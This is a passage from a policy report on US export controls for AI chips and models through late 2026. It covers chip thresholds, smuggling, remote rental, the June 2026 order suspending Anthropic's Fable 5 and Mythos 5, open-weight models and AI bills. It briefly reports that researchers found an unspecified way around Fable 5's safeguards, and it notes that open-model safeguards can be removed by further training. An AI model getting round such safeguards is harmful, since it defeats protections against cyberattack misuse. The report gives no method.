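By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. It later did the same to the faster H100 to make the H800. Both chips were legal because they did not meet the second condition for restriction.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
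| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Designed for China; restricted since October 2023 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Designed for China; restricted since October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Designed for China; blocked April 2025, allowed again from July 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Case-by-case licences after a change of policy in December 2025 |

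In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the link-speed condition, which ended legal sales of the A800 and H800. It also added a measure called performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its silicon area in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could have sold a buyer several small chips, each below the TPP limit, to connect together. The new rule covered data-centre chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more, unless their density was very low, and those with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 if their density was at least 3.2.

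Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Its TPP was only 15 per cent of the H100's, but it could read its memory about a fifth faster. Memory speed matters a great deal for inference (running a finished model to answer users), so the H20 was much more useful than one would expect from its TPP. Critics of the supercomputer limits would have recognised this problem.

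### The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion

These rules mainly targeted China and countries that might pass chips on to it. On 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, the Bureau published a worldwide system of controls. The Bureau wanted to stop chips from being diverted through third countries and to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

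The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips with few restrictions.
- Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland, faced caps.
- China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes remained almost completely excluded.

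A country in the middle tier could import chips with a combined TPP of up to 790 million through the end of 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. A government that signed an agreement with Washington could double this cap. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. A company that met strict security standards could apply for a separate allowance of up to about 320,000 chips.

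Large cloud companies based in top-tier countries could get general permission to build abroad, but they had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

The Framework was also the first American export control on AI models as a class. It covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Developers would have needed a licence to export the weights of a model trained with 10^26 operations or more, although companies from top-tier countries had a broad exemption. The control also applied to models trained abroad on American chips.

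A cluster of 25,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed would take about four months to reach the limit of 10^26 operations. Engineers usually estimate training operations as six times the number of parameters in use times the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model reads. By that estimate, a model with a trillion parameters in use would cross the limit after about 17 trillion tokens.

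The weights control applied only to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and exempted those less capable than the best open models. These limits made sense, since a licence can't recall a file that anyone can download, but they meant that the control could weaken whenever someone published a better open model. On 20 January, five days after the Framework appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a strong open-weight model. By the same formula, training its base model took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold.

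### Why the Framework lasted four months

Most of the Framework's requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision to protests from industry and from American partners and allies.

Nvidia and Oracle, which builds data centres, argued that buyers who reached their caps would turn to Chinese suppliers. Microsoft wanted the government to drop the caps on friendly countries but keep the security standards. The European Commission objected that the tiers divided the European Union's single market, because only ten of the 27 members were in the top tier. The Bureau itself said in May that the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them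 as second-class.

The AI developer Anthropic supported the Framework and wanted to reduce the limit on orders that needed no licence. It had a commercial interest in keeping chips from its competitors, while Nvidia had one in selling them. British textile manufacturers and machine makers had disagreed over machinery exports for similar reasons.

Lewis, who opposed the Framework, noted that when the United States refused to sell drones to Turkey, Turkey built its own drone industry, which now competes with American firms. The parallel with AI chips was not very close in 2025, because no foreign company could supply comparable chips in large numbers. In June, a Commerce official told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most or all of them for Chinese customers. But a worldwide cap would have given more than a hundred governments a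 reason to want another supplier, so Lewis's argument would have become stronger the longer the cap lasted.

The Framework's text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security removed it in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the change also deleted the control on model weights, though by then the government had restricted Anthropic's most advanced models through a separate order.

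### From banning the H20 to licensing the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, which stopped the sales. In July the government reversed the decision. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had personally lobbied President Trump, arguing that the United States was better off if China depended on American chips. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said publicly that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

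The American government relaxed its restriction on the H20, but Chinese officials were angry and told developers not to buy the chip. A few weeks later, China's internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia chips altogether.

In December 2025 Trump went further and agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance (TPP). Under a January 2026 rule, the Bureau would review licence applications case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The plan included a 25 per cent fee for the US government, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). This gave the government a financial interest in sales that it was supposed to judge on national security grounds.

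On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the licensing records public. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million chips, and the Bureau had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved total is more than 17 times the number of H100s the Framework's basic cap would have allowed India over three years.

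Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000 and Baidu for 43,000, though the Pentagon lists all three as Chinese military companies. The approvals covered chips from both AMD and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports that records marked the orders as "not shipped".

None of the approved chips had shipped by May, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A Commerce official told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia later said it had stopped them. Licence conditions may have slowed deliveries, and the Chinese government's preference for domestic chips probably did too. The records are therefore good evidence of what the United States was willing to allow, but they don't show that China's supply grew much.

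### Estimates of smuggling

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. In 2025 researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The researchers relied heavily on press reports, which cover an unknown share of the trade, so the range is more informative than the central figure.

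The Financial Times instead examined sales contracts and company filings and spoke to people involved in the deals. It concluded that Chinese buyers got at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips in the three months after the H20 ban. Sellers charged about $489,000 for a rack of eight B200s, a newer chip than the H200. At that price, $1 billion would have bought about 16,000 chips. The $1 billion is a minimum and covers only three months, so it doesn't show where the true number falls in the 2024 range.

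The newspaper put the markup at about 50 per cent over American prices, close to what smugglers of bulky British machinery charged in the 1830s. In December 2025 the Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Its members had used a familiar smuggling method, replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

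Much of the trade seems to pass through South-East Asia, where the Bureau had one export control officer for the whole region and Australasia. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and one of Nvidia's large customers there, was accused of helping provide restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues summarise a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated the company for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case moved to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026 the department put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods.

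### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can also rent chips that it can't import. The chips stay in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia, and the developer uses them over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as this business grew.

The October 2023 rule barred exports to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it did not clearly cover the rental of computing power. The Bureau had earlier advised that selling computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The Bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over rentals, but the bill has not become law.

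The Bureau restricted the practice anyway, in the interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates that to about 750 H100s or H200s. The rule also applies to companies from Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes.

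That is a low limit, but not a trivial amount of computing power. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours for the main training run of V3, the model behind R1. A company with 750 similar chips could do the same work in about five months, though it would need more computing power for the experiments before the run.

Several provisions are meant to stop data centres from avoiding the limit:

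- Separate sites count together if they operate as a single system.
- If a data centre refuses to provide enough information about its customers, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a violation.
- A data centre must get a licence if it starts serving Chinese customers above the limit after the chips arrive.
- Centres already doing so have 90 days to get one.

Data centres can still rent chips to Chinese companies for systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those used by online shops. Checking that the chips are used only for this may be as difficult as checking what buyers did with supercomputers. But a cloud company knows who pays for its chips and can cut off their access, which is impossible once the chips are in China.

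The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer's parent company is American. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved companies.

The legal basis for restricting remote access to chips is uncertain. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts that existing law lets the Bureau regulate a foreign company's rental service. The Bureau also claims that the 2023 rule already covered data centres where a Chinese company used more than half the computing power, and it has invited those who broke that rule to report themselves. Companies that relied on the Bureau's earlier advice have reason to object.

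### The defence bill

In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). A year earlier Nvidia and the White House had persuaded Congress to drop another of his proposals, which would have given American customers first claim on AI chips.

By December, after the disclosures about Megaspeed and the H200 licences, congressional leaders had agreed to put three chip measures into the final defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues had described an earlier draft as a permanent ban. The Chip Security Act would require a way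 to track exported chips, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment.

Nvidia and other companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On the Monday before Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud providers to use its own location software. This weakens the argument that tracking can't work, although software on a data centre's machines is most useful when the owner cooperates.

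The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that the AI OVERWATCH Act would also give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to the controls. Since 2022 the rules have changed often, sometimes within months and at the urging of one company. Congress could make them more stable, but a limit written into law can become outdated, as its 1990s notification threshold for supercomputers did.

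### Constraint and adaptation in China

The controls have made it harder for Chinese developers to get computing power. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. Companies have paid smugglers a large premium and rented chips in other countries. The applications for 3.4 million chips suggest a lot of unmet demand, though sellers may have asked for more than they expected to get.

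China's own chips have not yet replaced the ones it can't buy. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's. China's factories have trouble making advanced chips in large numbers without ASML's best machines, which the Dutch government bars the company from selling to China. The controls on chipmaking equipment may matter more in the long run than the controls on chips, because they limit how quickly China can make its own substitutes.

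Chinese developers have also adapted. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had built with slower links between chips to comply with the 2022 rule. DeepSeek's engineers largely worked around the slower links by reserving 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data and arranging the work so that the chips kept calculating while they exchanged results.

Phenomenal World argues that DeepSeek's success counts against the controls because the company either didn't need restricted chips or smuggled them, as a House committee concluded, in which case the ban didn't work. But Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023. If DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, as it says, V3 mainly shows that the controls' first threshold was badly chosen. It is weaker evidence of how a developer would manage without any chips of that quality.

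Tests of more recent models give a rough idea of the remaining gap. In July 2026 British and American government institutes tested the cyber skills of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. In 41 attempts to exploit a browser component, it never gained full control, while the best closed models did so an average of 20 times. Chinese developers were behind in this field, but the ability to carry out such attacks was still within their reach. The tests can't show how much of the gap was due to chips, since the companies also differ in money, data and experience.

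It is just as hard to know how much the controls sped up China's own chip industry. Lewis and Phenomenal World both argue that the controls encouraged it. But Huawei announced its first large AI training chip in 2018, four years before the controls, and the Chinese government was already spending heavily to become self-sufficient.

Supporters of selling chips to China hope that American competition will hold back Huawei. British competition held back Zurich's machine makers in the nineteenth century, but the Zurich makers' customers were free to buy British machines. China's government told its companies not to buy the H20, which protected Huawei from American competition.

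## AI models: controls on weights, access and open release

Controls on chips limit who can train a large AI model. Once a developer has trained one, a government that wants to keep it from foreigners has to control the model itself, and its options depend on who holds the weights. Some developers keep the weights secret and usually host the model on computers they control, so that customers can send it questions over the internet without seeing the weights. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, run and alter.

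Rozenshtein argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that export law fits secret weights best because they are the technology itself. Customs officers could do little to stop the weights from leaving the country, since a trillion-parameter model's weights fit on a portable drive. But the developer has its own reason to guard them, because a rival with a copy could sell the same service.

Such a control mainly burdens a developer's foreign staff, because giving them the weights can count as a deemed export. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, says in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally exempted emerging technologies from the deemed-export rules for fear of harming business. In June 2026 the Trump administration went much further and restricted use of a hosted model.

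### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing advanced models before release. Developers could offer "covered frontier models" to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The scheme was voluntary, and Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that the White House disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

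A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, especially against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who would use it to find and fix software weaknesses.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, apparently told the administration about it by phone. The two sides disagree about what followed. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, claimed that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it refused. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow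 weakness, which exposed no capability that other public models lacked.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Such a letter is a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular transaction, and it takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department had often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. This one required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

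Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, within hours because it had no reliable way to check in real time which users the order covered. A hosting company can usually estimate a customer's location from their internet address, but the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. To block only the people covered, Anthropic would have had to know the citizenship or immigration status of each user, including those who reached the models through another company's product.

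Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. A week later an American customer with employees in Canada, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the order.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place for these partners, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The exemption covered only Mythos 5, so the version with fewer safeguards became available again first. This makes sense if officials trusted known users more than software meant to restrain unknown ones.

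OpenAI restricted its new model, GPT-5.6, that same day. It received no such letter, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said this process shouldn't become "the long-term default" (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

Lutnick lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. In practice, Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions in July.

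Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that a new safeguard blocked the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also refused harmless requests more often. The company promised to give officials earlier access to important new models, and to lend staff and computing power for government testing. The June executive order had made early access voluntary, but after the shutdown Anthropic had a strong reason to offer it.

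### What made the model dangerous enough to control

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two ways to decide when a model needs controlling. Officials can ask whether the model adds materially to what an adversary could already do with other tools, or they can control any model that has a sensitive ability, even if other models have it too.

Anthropic's defence depended on the former test. The company tried the method reported by Amazon on several older and weaker models, some from other developers, and found that they could do the same things. One was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Exporters of computers and encryption had used the same foreign availability argument before. Anthropic's results deserve some caution because it ran the tests itself and wanted its product back, but the government published no evidence against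 them.

The argument for restricting a model based on its abilities alone is that a government can't take an ability back once it has spread, and proof of added danger may come too late. This rule is also much easier to apply, because officials don't have to know what every other model can do. But nearly every advanced model has some sensitive ability, so the rule does little to help officials decide which ones to restrict. Anthropic complained that applying the standard used against Fable to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

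Officials may also have had a reason they didn't give publicly. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that the government feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic denied that officials had ever raised this. The company was in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk in February, so some commentators suspected retaliation. The public record doesn't show whether either explanation is right, partly because the government acted through a private letter.

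### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal powers. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that nobody had used these powers to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

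Even if the department has the authority to control the model, it must still show that letting someone use it is an export. Under the regulations, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that an answer from a hosted model probably does not qualify, because the user never sees the weights, the design or the code. The Bureau of Industry and Security took the same view of remotely used software in its advice to companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would be unnecessary if the Bureau already had power over remote use.

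The government's most promising reply is that some answers are themselves technology, which the export regulations define broadly as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. If a model explains to a foreigner how to build a controlled hacking tool, the developer has arguably exported that explanation, just as an engineer would by emailing it. Rozenshtein finds this argument plausible. But it justifies controlling only the dangerous answers, and most answers aren't dangerous. To ban all use, the department would have to show that the developer's filters can't reliably stop the dangerous ones, which is what the two sides disagreed about. Lutnick's letter also named the models themselves, not any kind of answer.

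The department could also appeal to distillation, in which a developer trains one AI model on the outputs of another to reproduce some of its abilities. If a rival could copy much of a model by asking it enough questions, using the model might amount to receiving it gradually. Harvard Law Review counters this argument by comparing AI models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, the version a computer runs. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes, with great effort, work out the source code from it.

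The critics seem to have the better reading of the current rules, at least against a ban on all use. No court is likely to confirm this soon, because the department lifted the order a week after Legion LegalTech sued, which probably left little to decide. Daniel Bernstein's challenge to the encryption controls ended similarly.

The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad partly avoids the problem, because for new shipments the exporter needs the licence to ship the chip, which is plainly a physical export.

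### How allies reacted

Allied governments and companies lost access along with everyone else. At a G7 lunch with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, that power would damage American AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Some European lawmakers called this power a kill switch and argued that the European Union needed its own AI.

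CEPA, a Washington research institute, objected that the shutdown also took a defensive tool away from people protecting computer networks. *AI in the grip of state control?*, in the Indian newspaper Mint, pointed out that the order shut out foreign researchers at American laboratories, although global talent helped build American leadership in AI.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open-weight models as a hedge. They don't think most countries can afford to train their own leading model. So a control on American hosted models gives allies a reason to adopt models that Washington can't switch off. In 2026, the best of those were mostly Chinese.

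### Why published weights escape

A government can use a licensing requirement to stop a developer from sending weights abroad, or an order to stop it from serving customers. Neither works once the developer has published the weights, because other people then have their own copies. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that nobody can recall those copies and that users can get around the model's safeguards by training it a little further. The Diffusion Framework of 2025 left published weights out of its licensing for much the same reason.

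As long as Chinese companies publish their models, restricting American open releases probably wouldn't slow China down but would send universities, start-ups and governments to Chinese models, according to an article in Just Security. American publishers might also challenge restrictions on free speech grounds, as the encryption programmers did. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. The case for weights is weaker than the case for source code, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, while no person can read a file of weights.

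Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The most effective chokepoint is the developer's decision to publish, but for the leading open models only China can control it. In July 2026 Chinese officials were reportedly talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limits on sending weights abroad, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. China later proposed new export controls. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing can stop the flow of models, though it isn't doing so now.

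After a model's weights are published, states can still restrict access to the computers that run it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model takes at least 18 of them. That is too many for a home computer, but far fewer than the 750 or so chips that a foreign data centre can rent to Chinese companies without triggering the November rule. Chip controls can therefore limit how many people a Chinese company serves with such a model, but they can't stop a modest organisation from running one copy.

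Most businesses would rather rent a model from a hosting company than run it themselves, so governments could also target the hosts. Some American politicians want to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that sanctions are "on the table". Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Some of these companies sell the chips or cloud services that open models run on, so they could lose a lot of business. Hosts must obey the law of the country where they operate, but a foreign business can choose a host in another country.

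### How far behind the open models are

The lag between the best models and open-weight ones limits how long a control on closed models can keep an ability scarce. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a longer lag. In May 2026 it judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind, and in July it found another Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier.

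These estimates are not directly comparable, because the testers used different tasks and different models. An average can also hide large differences between abilities. In June, officials worried most about models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The best evidence on this ability is the assessment of Kimi K3 that the American centre and Britain's AI Security Institute published on 23 July. Woodward and Rogoyski report that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It scored 32 per cent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, ahead of the previous best open model at 24 per cent.

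These results allow a very rough estimate of the lag in cyber skills. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reported that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many attack steps as the best model eighteen months earlier. At that pace, going from 17 steps to 28.5 would take about five months. But the steps aren't equally hard, and progress must slow as models approach the last one.

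The testers turned off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities, but the public uses those models with the safeguards on. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, and its users could remove them anyway. So the gap between what an ordinary attacker can get from an open model and from a closed one may be smaller than the gap in test scores.

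Moonshot had announced K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by the 27th. The assessment therefore came out before the weights did, when a government with authority over Moonshot could still have delayed their release. Britain and the United States lacked that authority and could only describe the model.

### Distillation

A hosted model is hard to keep from rivals partly because of distillation, in which a rival can train its own model on the hosted model's answers without getting the weights. The rival still needs a decent model to start from and the chips to train it, and its model mostly picks up the skills that the rival's questions draw out. But distillation saves a lot of the work of discovering what good answers look like.

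In November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, Republican chairmen of two House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese AI models. According to the newspaper Yeni Şafak, they reported that federal investigators had found Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which disguise a customer's location, to collect the outputs of American models. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cyber defence agency had issued a similar warning in September.

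It is much harder to say how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Their progress also depends on their own research and the chips they can get, and the companies involved have little reason to publish an honest account. Some American officials want to punish distillation by restricting Chinese open models. An article in Tech Policy Press called banning them a terrible idea but argued that open models should still meet the same safety requirements as closed ones.

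An order like the one of 12 June isn't well suited to stopping distillation, because people who already use false names wouldn't apply for a licence. To stop it, developers would have to verify their customers' identities and watch for suspicious patterns of questions, which is slower and also burdens honest customers. If these checks worked, rivals would probably fall further behind, but they would keep whatever they had already copied.

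### American companies that use Chinese models

Garbarino and Moolenaar also looked at who uses Chinese models in the United States. Airbnb told them it used Alibaba's models in customer support. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had built its flagship model on one from Moonshot. DoorDash had approved several families of Chinese models for its operations. The companies chose these models largely because they were good and cheap. The investigation did not establish that this use had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive information.

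The report called for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. The government could probably enforce this restriction on use, since it knows its own computers and contractors. Elsewhere, even counting the users would be difficult, because a company that alters and renames a downloaded model doesn't have to tell anyone where it came from. The report therefore proposed a list of components for AI systems, similar to the ingredients list on a food label.

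In mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs developers' requests to different models, according to National Law Review. Many companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google rather than through OpenRouter, so the Chinese share of all AI use is probably much smaller. It is still too large for these models to be considered a niche product.

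American companies are now lobbying to keep access to this foreign technology and to domestic open models. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### Which developers the laws cover

Lutnick's order applied to two models by name. Legislators who want a general rule have tried to cover the most dangerous models without burdening every programmer, mostly by using the amount of computation used in training as the criterion. Some also consider the developer's yearly revenue.

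| Law or bill | Training operations | Revenue | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | more than 10^25 | no threshold | in force |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | more than 10^26 | more than $500 million for the heaviest duties | in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | more than 10^26 | more than $500 million | takes effect in January 2027 |
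| Utah's HB 286 | more than 10^26 | at least $500 million for the heaviest duties | failed in 2026 |

These laws mostly require safety plans, testing or reports of serious incidents, and they don't forbid publishing weights. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the Utah bill died in the state senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed".

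Computation is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. But it is a poor guide to danger. The base model behind DeepSeek's R1 took only about a third of the computation needed to reach even the European threshold. Developers can also stay far below the thresholds by distilling a strong model into a small one. New York's legislature tried to address distillation in the version it passed in 2025, which counted a model distilled from a covered one if the computing cost exceeded $5 million.

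The supercomputer limits became outdated as ordinary machines got faster. A limit on training computation becomes outdated in the same way, because more developers can afford to cross it as chips improve. Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability without crossing it. The EU can partly address this second problem, because the European Commission can apply the same rules to a model below the threshold if it finds the model dangerous enough.

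A revenue test can instead leave out a laboratory that has billions of dollars from investors but nothing yet to sell. Such a laboratory could train a very powerful model with revenue below $500 million. In California it would still have some duties, such as reporting serious incidents, but it would not have to publish a full safety framework. Companies that modify someone else's published model often fall outside the rules as well. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a company counts as the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

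### The bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law of this kind. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft House bill that would also have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI. Soon afterwards, 203 state legislators signed a letter opposing the block on state laws.

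On 23 July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would have barred states from imposing their own requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

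The Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed a stronger measure, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also have let the government block the release of an unsafe model, and let the company challenge the decision in court. Anthropic had asked for such a power with clear rules and limits, and had complained that the June letter had neither. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

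That day Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord that relies largely on voluntary steps, such as having auditors assess safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself and bristled at anything that might slow it down.

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won both chambers in November, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for compulsory safety frameworks, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain while Trump is president. He can veto bills, and Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. Pending bills will lapse if they don't pass before the new Congress meets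 in January. One of them is the Remote Access Security Act, the only bill written to settle whether the Commerce Department can control remote use.

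## Where enforcement held, where it failed, and how restrictions ended

Of the six historical restrictions and two AI restrictions compared in the table, only the bans on heritable genome editing have come close to stopping what they forbid. Several others delayed a technology or changed who could easily get it, and a few did little of either.

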